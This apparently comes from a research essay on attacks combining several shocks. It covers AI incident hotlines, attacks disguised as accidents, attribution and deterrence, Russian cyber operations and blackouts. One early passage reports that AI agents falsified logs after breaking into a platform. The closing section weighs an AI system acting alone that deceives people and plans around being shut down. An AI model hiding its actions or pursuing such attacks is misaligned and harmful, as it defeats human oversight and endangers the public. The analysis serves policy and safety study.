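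The newest planned channel is for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. Within a week, both governments had announced plans for a channel for such incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

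A US-China channel on AI could help if an autonomous system attacked infrastructure in one country and that country's government suspected the other country. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche calls a hotline a step in the right direction but says it is unclear how either side would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

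A government also cannot warn another about an incident it has not discovered. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says the United States and China would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. These measures may not be enough if an AI system hides what it has done. VOA notes that agents built with OpenAI models falsified logs after breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that news of any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

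The US and Chinese governments have committed to the channel, but it does not yet work as a safeguard. By mid-November they had not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) did not report that the channel had launched.

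Military contacts have made more progress. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a US-Chinese working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. In Shenzhen, the United States, China and Russia promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that they set no deadline or format for it.

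Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before an emergency, so that officials learn whom to call and how the other side normally responds. Their organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, also has a project called CATALINK, which aims to build a crisis communications system that keeps working when ordinary networks may not.

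## Attacks disguised as accidents or natural events

A government that believes a disaster is an accident has no reason to use a hotline. An attacker who passes off an attack as an equipment fault or a natural outbreak therefore avoids retaliation, at least for a time. The disguise also slows diagnosis, because investigators usually look for ordinary causes first. It can also lead responders to the wrong remedy, as when engineers keep replacing a machine that someone is sabotaging.

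Some attackers want the victim to know it was attacked. A third party trying to start a catalytic war, for example, needs the victim to blame the wrong country.

### What a delay costs

If harm doubles every three days, a delay of *t* days multiplies it by 2^(*t*/3). A nine-day delay makes it eight times as large, so an outbreak that health workers could have stopped at 50 cases reaches 400. If they spend those nine days on the wrong remedy, they also use up supplies and staff time needed for the right one.

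A disguise can have most of its effect in the first week or two, even if investigators see through it later. An attacker who wants to avoid punishment needs the disguise to last much longer, since a government can retaliate or prosecute years after the event.

A delay in identifying the cause matters less when the harm has stopped growing. If a fire has destroyed a substation, the repair is much the same whatever caused the fire, and nine days of doubt do little harm unless an arsonist is free to strike again.

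### How the truth came out

In September and October 1984, 751 people in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, fell ill with salmonella. Members of a nearby religious commune, the Rajneeshees, had contaminated food in local restaurants. They were rehearsing a plan to keep opponents away from the polls in that November's county election.

*The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* describes how investigators soon found that bacterial samples from the affected restaurants matched one another and shared a trait found in only 2% of comparable salmonella, which suggested a single origin. But the contaminated food differed from one restaurant to the next. In one case it was a salad dressing, although the dry mix used to make it was clean. A bad delivery from one supplier would probably have affected the same food everywhere.

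Investigators considered deliberate contamination but judged it unlikely, according to a 1997 paper by the epidemiologist Thomas Török and colleagues. Nobody had claimed responsibility, there was no obvious motive, and they knew of no earlier attack like it. Officials instead suspected poor hygiene among food handlers. A year later, the commune's leader fell out with his closest aides and publicly accused them of the poisoning. Police searched the commune and found a matching strain in its laboratory, and two of the aides pleaded guilty in 1986. The mistake probably did little to prolong the outbreak, because restaurants had closed their salad bars in late September, which was the right response to either cause.

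In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped by accident from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so it had a strong motive to hide the source, and it blamed contaminated meat. Health teams confiscated meat and disinfected patients' kitchens, which did nothing for people who had already inhaled spores. They also gave antibiotics to patients' households and offered vaccination in the district, so the response was partly right. But inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause illness, and teams who knew the real cause could have immediately looked for everyone who had been downwind, including people who were not yet ill.

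After the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, the KGB seized hospital records, but two local pathologists kept tissue samples and notes. President Boris Yeltsin finally acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the military laboratory, and livestock had died further along the same line. Contaminated meat, the official Soviet explanation, would not have caused deaths in that pattern.

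The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges in ways that resembled ordinary mechanical trouble, while showing operators normal readings. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that its makers wanted the Iranians to blame bad parts or incompetence, and that the plant dismissed some of its staff. In June 2010, a small security company in Belarus found the worm while examining an Iranian customer's computer that kept restarting. Researchers elsewhere then spent months working out its purpose. They found that the code acted only on a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, which ruled out an accident. Journalists have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

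All these disguises eventually failed, or we would not know about them. Nobody can say how many others have held.

### Cables in the Baltic Sea

*Attribution* means establishing whether an event was deliberate and, if so, who was responsible. When a seabed cable breaks, ship-tracking data can often identify the vessel within hours, but it doesn't show what the crew intended.

On 25 December 2024 the oil tanker *Eagle S*, sailing from Russia, dragged its anchor across the Gulf of Finland and damaged a power cable and four telecommunications cables between Finland and its neighbours. The power cable, Estlink 2, stayed out of service until June, so it was still broken in February when Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania disconnected from the Russian grid, as they had long planned. If someone timed the damage deliberately, they picked a period when the Baltic states especially needed a backup.

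Finnish police boarded the ship at once, and prosecutors charged the captain and two officers, who blamed a technical fault. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case. It held that the damage was an incident of navigation outside Finland's territorial waters, so under the law of the sea only the ship's flag state, the Cook Islands, or the officers' home countries could prosecute. It did not decide whether anyone had dropped the anchor on purpose. Prosecutors appealed.

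In another case, Sweden seized the cargo ship *Vezhen* in January 2025 after a cable to Latvia broke. About a week later, a prosecutor concluded that bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship were to blame. Swedish accident investigators also examined the *Yi Peng 3*, a Chinese ship linked to two broken cables in November 2024, but could not determine whether its crew had acted deliberately. The three cases don't show a campaign of sabotage, but they show that a saboteur may escape punishment by claiming carelessness, even when the ship has been identified.

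### When accidents look like an attack

Investigators can also suspect an attack that never happened. Between 12 and 16 November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed worldwide, the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures across the United States, and a fault at the bank JPMorgan Chase delayed payments. On 17 November, Apple services and an internal network at the National Security Agency also had problems. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Schumer called the timing "too coincidental" and asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official view that these were ordinary failures.

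Microsoft's preliminary account, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, describes an accidental cascade in the *gateway*, a group of servers that direct traffic to its email and other services:

1. A software fix in July introduced a defect that caused no observed trouble for more than three months.
2. By 12 November, an unrelated problem had taken nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity offline.
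3. About 15 hours before the outage, a routine switch sent traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, through the same gateway.
4. At peak US demand the extra load triggered the defect, and servers stopped responding.
5. The system redirected their traffic to the remaining servers, which then failed as well. In less than two hours, more than 80% were unresponsive.
6. A separate fault disabled the barriers that should have contained the failure.

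Motter and Lai modelled this kind of overload. Microsoft said the missing capacity was manageable by itself, and neither the defect nor the Teams switch had done visible harm alone. Almost all of the loss therefore came from the three interacting, which nobody had planned.

Microsoft needed time to diagnose its global outage even with full access to its own equipment. The outage began at 16:20 UTC, and El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that engineers took until 19:20 to establish that the problem was missing servers rather than a surge in traffic. Recovery was slow because the traffic backlog overwhelmed servers as they returned. Email was down for almost 24 hours. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that in Britain some hospitals cancelled operations and some staff went back to paper records.

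The FAA's failure began at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where a technician from the contractor L3Harris was installing a router. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that the technician had forced the installation through without realising the fibre-optic line was faulty, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. A flood of signals then spread through the network. Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The problem affected both primary and backup lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026).

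The parties still disagreed about the details almost three weeks later. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told the Senate that the contractor had misconfigured the router and created a "loop of data". The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose subsidiary made the device, said it had worked as configured.

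This dispute is some evidence against an attack. A company facing blame for grounding the country's flights would have good reason to report any signs of sabotage it found, and neither company reported any.

Officials rejected the idea of an attack early on. On 14 November, before investigators had found the root cause, Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything nefarious" (IBTimes UK, *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*, 2026). Four days later Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, relying on what officials knew at the time, told the House that the outages were separate and linked to maintenance and technical changes (Gooding, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*, 2026).

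Hanson (2026) reports in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that the federal board created to examine serious cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025. The affected organisations have therefore largely investigated themselves.

At least one real attack took place that week. Security researchers found malicious code in a website tool that about 200 companies use, Hindustan Times reports. Nobody has linked it to the outages, but officials busy explaining a run of accidents could easily overlook a simultaneous intrusion.

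### How much a coincidence proves

Schumer's suspicion rests on how unlikely the cluster seems if the failures were accidental. To judge it, one also has to ask how likely such a cluster would be under attack, and how common attacks are to begin with. Bayes' rule combines these:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the evidence if there was an attack, divided by the probability of seeing it if there was not. Suppose the prior odds of a coordinated attack are 1 to 999, and a cluster of failures like this one is 20 times more likely if there was an attack than if there was not. The new odds are 20 to 999, so the probability of an attack has risen from 0.1% to about 2%, and the cluster is still almost certainly an accident. The likelihood ratio would have to reach 999 before an attack became as likely as not.

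Accidental clusters are also more common than they seem. If major outages happen at random about once a month, then about once every seven years an outage will be followed by at least two more within five days. At two outages a month, this happens about once a year, or seven times as often.

Clayton told lawmakers that the rate might have risen because organisations were patching and upgrading their systems faster than before. According to The Vanguard USA, two unnamed sources linked most of the outages to a rush to fix vulnerabilities with the help of AI. Faster patching may explain some of the outages, but it is a poor explanation for the two largest, because Microsoft's defect dated from July and the FAA's contractor was replacing old copper lines.

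Finding a specific fault further lowers the probability that the event was an attack. If investigators are ten times as likely to find a convincing innocent fault after an accident as after an attack, finding one lowers the probability from 2% to about 0.2%. Some probability remains because a skilled attacker would try to leave an innocent explanation behind.

### The attacker's dilemma

An attacker who wants a large interaction effect needs the shocks to come close together, but the closer they come, the harder it is to believe in a coincidence. Suppose that each further failure that fits the pattern is again 20 times likelier under attack, even allowing for those that have already happened:

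| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| The original cluster | 20 | 2% |
| One more failure that fits | 400 | 29% |
| Two more failures that fit | 8,000 | 89% |

Spreading the attacks over several months would keep suspicion low, but responders could recover between them, and much of the joint harm would disappear.

The dilemma is weaker for an attacker who exploits a natural shock. Storms break equipment anyway, so a power failure in a blizzard is only weak evidence of sabotage, and investigators have to rely on what they find at the site or in the computers. Those findings may not show who was responsible. In Poland, investigators established that there had been an attack but disagreed about who was behind it.

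How certain a government needs to be that an event was an attack depends on what it intends to do. If preserving records and checking similar systems would save 100 times what it costs in a real attack, it is worth doing even when the probability of an attack is 2%, because the expected saving is twice the cost. A government that retaliated at the same probability would almost always be punishing someone for an accident.

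### Scoring unusual outbreaks

Disease outbreaks raise the same problem, and researchers have developed scoring tools to address it. Roland Grunow and Ernst-Jürgen Finke published the best-known one in 2002. Investigators score an outbreak on several criteria, weight each score by the criterion's importance, and add up the results. A high total suggests a deliberate release, though direct proof of one would make scoring unnecessary. Grunow and Finke applied the tool to an outbreak of tularaemia, a disease people can catch from rodents, in Kosovo after the 1999 war, and concluded that a deliberate release was unlikely. *Mathematical models and analysis tools for risk assessment of unnatural epidemics*, a review of such methods, lists factors including the political and military situation, the traits of the pathogen and the features of the epidemic.

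No single criterion reliably distinguishes an attack from a natural outbreak. An unusual germ is suspicious, but *Natural outbreaks and bioterrorism* notes that the Oregon attackers used a common kind of salmonella, while natural outbreaks have involved some of the most feared agents, such as Ebola.

Chen, Chughtai and MacIntyre (2019), in *Recalibration of the Grunow–Finke Assessment Tool*, tested the tool on 11 past outbreaks whose origins were known. It identified only three of the eight unnatural outbreaks, but classified all three natural ones correctly. They then tried 238 modified versions until they had one that classified all 11 correctly. That version also classified two further outbreaks correctly.

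This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because with 238 versions and only 11 outbreaks, one version could fit well partly by luck. Three natural outbreaks are also far too few to measure the tool's false-alarm rate. A tool that wrongly flagged a third of natural outbreaks would still get all three right about 30% of the time.

False alarms matter because deliberate outbreaks are so rare. If a tool catches every deliberate outbreak but also flags 5% of natural ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 20, as in the outage example. If one outbreak in 1,000 is deliberate, a flagged outbreak has only about a 2% chance of being deliberate, which is enough to justify collecting more samples but not to accuse anyone.

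*Analysis of COVID-19 outbreak origin in China in 2019* rejects two other tools because they distinguish only between natural and deliberate outbreaks, and an accidental release such as the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak fits neither category. Its own method gives COVID-19 a score of 17 as an accidental release and 12 as a natural outbreak. The five-point gap comes from five yes-or-no judgements, four of which concern the population at risk, such as its location and size. Another assessor could easily answer these differently, and the totals are not probabilities, so the scores cannot settle the origin of COVID-19, which scientists still dispute.

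Health agencies rarely use any of these tools. *Converging and emerging threats to health security* reports that the Grunow–Finke criteria are little known in public health and that agencies assume by default that outbreaks are natural. That assumption is usually right, but it delayed the discovery that the Oregon outbreak was deliberate.

### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models how doubt about the culprit affects deterrence. Several potential attackers face one defender, who has only unreliable evidence about whether an attack took place and who carried it out. The defender wants to punish only the guilty party.

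A simplified example with invented numbers shows the main results. X and Y attack equally often. Investigators find evidence against X after 40% of X's attacks and, by mistake, after 5% of Y's. Given such evidence, the chance that X is guilty is 40/45, or 89%. The defender retaliates against X if that chance is at least 75%.

| Change | Chance that X is guilty, given evidence against X | Share of X's attacks that lead to retaliation |
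|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 40% |
| Y attacks four times as often as X | 67% | 0% |
| New sensors detect another 30% of each side's attacks, but the evidence always points to X | 67% | 0% |
| A new test confirms X's guilt in three-quarters of the cases where X is guilty, and never wrongly | 100% if confirmed, 67% if not | 30% |

In the second row, Y's aggression makes X a less likely suspect, so X can attack more freely too. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers can encourage one another in this way without coordinating.

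The third row shows how better detection can backfire. The sensors find more attacks but cannot distinguish X's from Y's, perhaps because Y copies X's tools. The new evidence looks just like the old, so the defender stops trusting any of it.

In the last row the defender has better information, yet X faces retaliation less often. Before the test existed, the defender acted on 89% certainty. With the test, a case without confirmation looks doubtful, so the defender holds back. Baliga and colleagues warn against pursuing too much certainty for this reason, though the test does stop the defender from punishing X for Y's attacks.

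The example exaggerates the effect because it keeps the rate of attacks fixed. If X stopped fearing retaliation, it would attack more and again become a more likely suspect, so retaliation would not fall to zero.

Other improvements do strengthen deterrence in the model. Reducing false alarms helps, and so does detecting more attacks if the extra detections do not make culprits harder to identify. Deterrence even improves when the defender misses an attack it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong country. A defender also gains by committing to a retaliation policy in advance, but the best policy is not always a harsher one, because a country that expects to be punished for others' attacks has less to gain from restraint.

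These results depend on attackers fearing retaliation and knowing roughly what the defender can detect. A sensor can't deter attackers who don't know about it, and a terrorist group that wants society to collapse may not care about punishment. A disguise is useful to such a group mainly because it delays recognition of the attack.

Accidents are false alarms in this model, so fewer accidents should strengthen deterrence. In the earlier example, cutting major outages from two a month to one made accidental clusters about seven times rarer. If attacks stay equally likely, the likelihood ratio of a cluster rises from 20 to about 140, and the probability that an attack caused it rises from 2% to about 12%.

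## What makes coordinated attacks across several domains hard

Even an attacker who fears no retaliation can fail, because a combined attack has more steps than a single attack. The attacker has to predict how each shock will spread, keep the whole plan secret, and have every part ready at the same time.

### How the chances multiply

If a plan needs five independent steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is

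0.8⁵ = 0.33

If an attack requires ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the whole attack has about an 11% chance. A planner who considers the steps one at a time can easily miss this, because each one looks likely to work.

The calculation assumes that every step is necessary, that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets only one try. The odds improve if any of these assumptions is wrong:

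| Change to the plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Any four of the five steps are enough | 74% |
| Any three are enough | 94% |
| Each step has an independent backup that also works 80% of the time | 82% |
| The attacker can make three independent attempts at the whole plan | 70% |
| A natural shock takes the place of two steps | 51% |
| The steps always succeed or fail together | 80% |

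Partial success is worth less to an attacker who wants a large interaction effect between two shocks, because the effect disappears if either shock fails. Repeated attempts are also worth less than the table suggests, because a failed attempt usually shows the defender what to fix.

Backups require more people and preparation, which can expose the plan. If each of the five backups adds a 5% chance of exposing everything, the chance of success falls from 82% to 63%. If each adds more than about 17%, the attacker would do better without them.

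### Where plans fail

Cascades are hard to predict even in simulations like those of Buldyrev and colleagues, and attackers have misjudged real systems too. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) describes how the Russian group Sandworm used a popular Ukrainian accounting program to spread NotPetya, malware that destroyed data, in June 2017. One expert estimated that it disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine. It also reached organisations in 65 countries, and forensic analysts concluded that the attackers had underestimated how far it could spread.

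Rehearsal also has limits, because a practice copy of the target will lack anything the attacker has not noticed. In May 2014 hackers disrupted the computers of Ukraine's election commission four days before a presidential vote, but they had overlooked the commission's backups, and the vote went ahead. In December 2016 Sandworm tried to damage equipment at a substation near Kyiv, but the malware sent meaningless commands because its developers made a basic addressing error.

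A test on the real target might catch such mistakes, but it might also alert the victim. Sandworm may have run one in May 2017, when it sent other malware through the same accounting company and infected 134 victims. It still failed to foresee how far NotPetya would spread.

Secrecy gets harder as the number of participants grows. If each person has an independent 1% chance a year of talking or getting caught, the annual chance of at least one leak is 10% with ten people, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200. Leaders can divide people into cells so that one leak reveals only part of the plan, but cells that know little about one another are harder to coordinate. Each additional hacked computer also adds another chance of discovery.

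Discovery stops an attack only if someone acts on it. Sandworm cut off electricity in western Ukraine in December 2015. All the affected companies had found signs of the intrusion months earlier but, according to Maschmeyer, none of them reported it or acted on it.

Attackers also lose access over time. If a capability has a 95% chance of surviving each month, it has a 54% chance of lasting a year. An attacker who needs three such capabilities has only a 16% chance of keeping all of them for a year, if they fail independently. Waiting for the best moment is therefore much riskier for a combined attack than for a single one, although Volt Typhoon's five years inside some American networks show that access can last much longer than this example assumes.

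Finally, an attack can also harm the attacker. NotPetya hit Rosneft, Russia's state-owned oil company, and the United States responded with sanctions and criminal charges against Russian officers.

### The subversive trilemma

Maschmeyer argues that these difficulties are linked, so that solving one makes another worse. He classes hacking as *subversion*, the secret exploitation of an adversary's own systems to harm it, and judges operations by three variables:

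- *Speed* is the time from the start of an operation until it has an effect.
- *Intensity* combines the severity of the effect on each target with the number of targets.
- *Control* is the attacker's command of the target system and of the effects.

An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target, so mistakes and early discovery become more likely. Attacking more systems, or more sensitive ones, also increases these risks. Keeping control of the effects requires long preparation and usually a narrower attack. Maschmeyer concludes that an attacker can maximise at most two of speed, intensity and control. Stuxnet, for example, combined intensity with control but took about five years to develop.

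He tested the theory on five Russian-sponsored operations in Ukraine:

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What limited its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers disrupted for up to 20 hours | The commission had backups |
| Power companies, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power for up to 6 hours | Staff switched to manual control |
| Kyiv substation, 2016 | 31 months | Loss of 203 MW for 75 minutes | The malware partly failed, and staff switched to manual control |
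| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 0.5% of Ukraine's GDP lost | It spread out of control |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets affected | The attackers restricted its spread |

The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid was a small compounded attack. Besides causing a blackout, the hackers flooded the power companies' telephone lines and deleted data to slow the repair, but staff restored power the same day. Only NotPetya measurably weakened Ukraine, and the country still continued to move closer to the European Union.

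The pattern fits the theory, but five operations in one country, four of them by the same group, are a small sample. The theory is also hard to refute. NotPetya was quick to prepare and severe, yet it counts as support because the attackers lost control. Maschmeyer's measures of control also include how quickly the victim undid the damage, so a brief outage counts partly as poor control by definition.

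He also thinks it unlikely that Russia was mainly experimenting on Ukraine, partly because Sandworm had not reused its 2016 tools when he wrote. Since then, an attempt on Ukraine's grid in April 2022 followed the pattern of the earlier two, which makes experimentation more plausible.

Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, accepts that hackers face trade-offs between speed, intensity and control, but disputes how much these limit them. He argues that the trade-offs are not unique to subversion, because bomber commanders in the Second World War faced them too. He would add secrecy as a fourth variable, because attackers choose how much of it they need. He also thinks that studying operations one at a time overlooks how many small attacks can add up and how a single attack can reach many victims. The Russian intrusion through the software company SolarWinds,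 for instance, gave access to 18,000 organisations.

Replying to Healey in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) says that a bomb keeps its destructive power after the enemy discovers it, while a hacking tool may not. He agrees that one attack can reach many victims, but says that the risk of losing control grows with scale. Healey had also cited Nitro Zeus, an American plan to disable Iran's air defences by hacking at the start of a war. Maschmeyer points out that the United States never carried out the plan, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

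Maschmeyer's answer on scale is convincing for a state with a specific aim, such as keeping Ukraine out of the European Union. It is weaker for an attacker who wants indiscriminate damage and would not mind if malware spread too far. That attacker would still need to control the timing to exploit another shock, but this may be easier than controlling the spread. Sandworm chose the day NotPetya activated, even though it could not predict where the malware would spread.

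### Cyber and military action in Ukraine

Russia has had more practice than almost any other state at using hacking and military force against the same country. *Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov, 2017) was the first statistical analysis of whether cyberattacks and fighting affect each other in war. Using records of events in Ukraine after 2014 and in Syria's civil war, it found that cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting.

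Hackers on both sides in Ukraine had difficulty even responding to events on the battlefield. Kostyuk and Zhukov found that the timing of cyberattacks in Syria was independent of the fighting. If commanders had routinely combined the two, their timing should have been related. But a rare, well-timed attack might not show up in an average over many attacks, and the records cannot include operations that stayed secret.

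The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave Russia another chance to combine cyber and conventional attacks. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022) describes how hacking could in principle help an army, for example by blinding radar so that forces can approach unseen or by disrupting the enemy's command systems. In practice, Jon Bateman's 2022 paper for the Carnegie Endowment found, Russian cyberattacks may have contributed modestly to the initial invasion but did negligible damage afterwards. The strongest candidate for a battlefield effect was an attack on modems that used the Viasat satellite network. Bateman considers it plausible but unconfirmed that this attack hampered Ukrainian communications at the front.

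Security companies have reported closer coordination. CybelAngel's *Russia-Ukraine*, for example, states that surges in cyberattacks align with military events. This is weak evidence, partly because the company sells protection against such attacks. In a war with frequent strikes, cyberattacks and strikes will also often coincide by chance. If missiles fall on a third of all days, about a third of randomly timed cyberattacks will happen on those days.

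A stronger candidate for a coordinated attack dates from 10 October 2022, when the Russian hacking group Sandworm caused a power cut at a Ukrainian substation on the first day of Russia's mass missile strikes on the energy system. Mandiant, the security company that investigated, reported that Sandworm might have had the capability ready up to three weeks earlier and might have been waiting for a particular moment, but it lacked the evidence to link the cyberattack to the missile strikes. The missiles did far more damage than the cyberattack, whether or not Russia coordinated the two.

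### The raid on Caracas

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas, and parts of the city lost power. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies had been "layering different effects" to clear a path for the operation. President Trump said the lights had gone out because of "a certain expertise we have". RUSI notes that neither man explained what Cyber Command did.

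Unnamed officials told The New York Times that American hackers cut the power and disrupted air defence radars, according to SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro's capture substantiated*. They said the hackers restored electricity in Caracas within minutes, but some neighbourhoods near the base where Maduro was staying had none for up to three days. Latin Times adds that planners timed the blackout to help aircraft approach undetected before dawn.

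Hacking probably did not cause the whole blackout. *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (Brumfield) reports that photographs, videos and witness accounts show significant physical damage to at least three substations, which could also explain why some areas waited days for power. *Hacking the Grid* (Zonouz, 2026), however, states as fact that the cause was purely digital.

If the officials' account is right, Caracas is a clearer example of coordination than anything known from Ukraine, and it partly answers Maschmeyer's point that Nitro Zeus never went ahead. But the operation had one limited aim and needed darkness for only one night. The attacker was also among the world's most capable, and Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) describes Venezuela's grid as exceptionally fragile.

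### Do societies break?

An attacker who wants a blackout to cause chaos also relies on people to riot. Johansmeyer (2025) argues in *Lights Out* that people rarely riot during blackouts. No cyberattack has caused a mass blackout, so he examines blackouts with other causes.

In 2003 about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada lost power, for at least 29 hours by one account, but there was no unrest and little looting. In August 2021 Hurricane Ida cut power to more than a million households in Louisiana, and nearly half still had none a week later. Ida was part of a compound disaster, since it was extremely hot, hospitals were under severe pressure from COVID-19, and another major hurricane had hit the state a year before. It caused no unrest either.

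The main exception is New York in 1977, when a 25-hour blackout set off riots that may have accounted for up to 80% of the economic damage. A blackout in 1965 had caused no such riots. Johansmeyer argues that unrest depends mainly on grievances people already hold, and counts only 22 cases worldwide since 1970 in which a disaster led to unrest. Other researchers have counted 176 and 225, so the total depends heavily on which cases qualify.

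He also questions a 2015 scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, in which a cyberattack leaves 93 million Americans without power and costs between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. The 2003 blackout affected more than half as many people and cost less than $10 billion. The comparison is a useful check, but costs also depend on how long the power stays off.

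Hurricanes are an imperfect guide to deliberate attacks because an attacker, unlike a storm, could choose a moment when people are already angry. New York alone had major blackouts in 1965, 1977 and 2003, and the one in 1977 led to riots, so the risk of riots may be much higher at some times than the worldwide record suggests. But an attacker would have to recognise such a time in advance, and Johansmeyer cites the contrast between 1965 and 1977 as a sign of how hard that is.

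Help might also take longer to arrive. After a hurricane, regions that escaped the storm send crews and supplies, but an adversary able to hit several regions at once, or to strike again after repairs, could delay them. Johansmeyer cites a study that found only 34 major blackouts of more than 100 hours worldwide between 1965 and 2015, so there is little evidence about how people would behave in a months-long national blackout.

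People may also react differently when someone is to blame. They could turn on a government that failed to protect them, or unite against the attacker. Ukrainians have endured years of strikes on their energy system without the mass unrest that Johansmeyer's critics fear, which supports his view. But a country fighting off an invasion has unusually strong reasons to hold together.

Most of Johansmeyer's cases come from the United States, and he acknowledges that they may not apply everywhere. He relies partly on an insurance database, which can miss unrest that damages mainly uninsured property. The danger may be greater in weaker states, since Berrebi and Ostwald found that terrorism rises after deadly disasters.

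Unrest is also a poor measure of harm. Johansmeyer's evidence suggests that an attack that relies on riots to bring down a government will probably fail. But a long blackout can kill people without any riots, by depriving them of cooling, clean water or medical care. Hurricane Ida directly or indirectly killed more than 80 people, some of them through heat exhaustion.

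## Whether advanced AI would coordinate shocks better than states

States that have tried to combine attacks have lacked enough staff, secrecy and foresight. Advanced AI could ease some of these shortages, since one system can run as thousands of copies that work continuously. How much this helps depends on which shortage limits the attacker and whether anyone is directing the AI.

### Three kinds of attacker

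A *state without advanced AI* relies on its own officials, soldiers, spies and hackers. A *state using advanced AI* has the same people but gives much of their planning and computer work to AI systems. An *AI system acting alone* pursues an aim that no government gave it, though it may get people's help by paying or deceiving them. To compare their abilities rather than their motives, this section assumes that all three want to cause two shocks with a large interaction effect.

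| | State without advanced AI | State using advanced AI | AI system acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Good for weather and elections, poor for cascades | Somewhat better, but still poor for cascades | Similar, with less secret intelligence |
| Parallel work | Needs trained staff | Much greater | Much greater while it has computers to run on |
| Long plans | Has carried out plans lasting years | Better if people check the work | Unproven beyond several days |
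| Secrecy | Worsens as staff numbers grow | Fewer people, more computer records | No staff to talk, but developers may see its records |
| Patience | Years | Years | Depends on how soon someone might shut it down |
| Access | Hackers, spies and insiders | The same, with faster hacking | Hacking and deception |
| Physical reach | Armed forces and agents abroad | The same | Only people and machines it can hire, deceive or control |

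The entries in the first column rest on a record of real operations. Those for AI rest mostly on tests, and one incident.

### Long plans

The best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it compares models' success on software tasks with the time skilled people need for them. In simplified form, it fits this curve:

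P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *β* determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *β* is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks. A plan with no room for error depends on the task length at which the model succeeds 99% of the time, which is only about seven minutes.

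In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks, which left too few hard ones to measure its limit precisely. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

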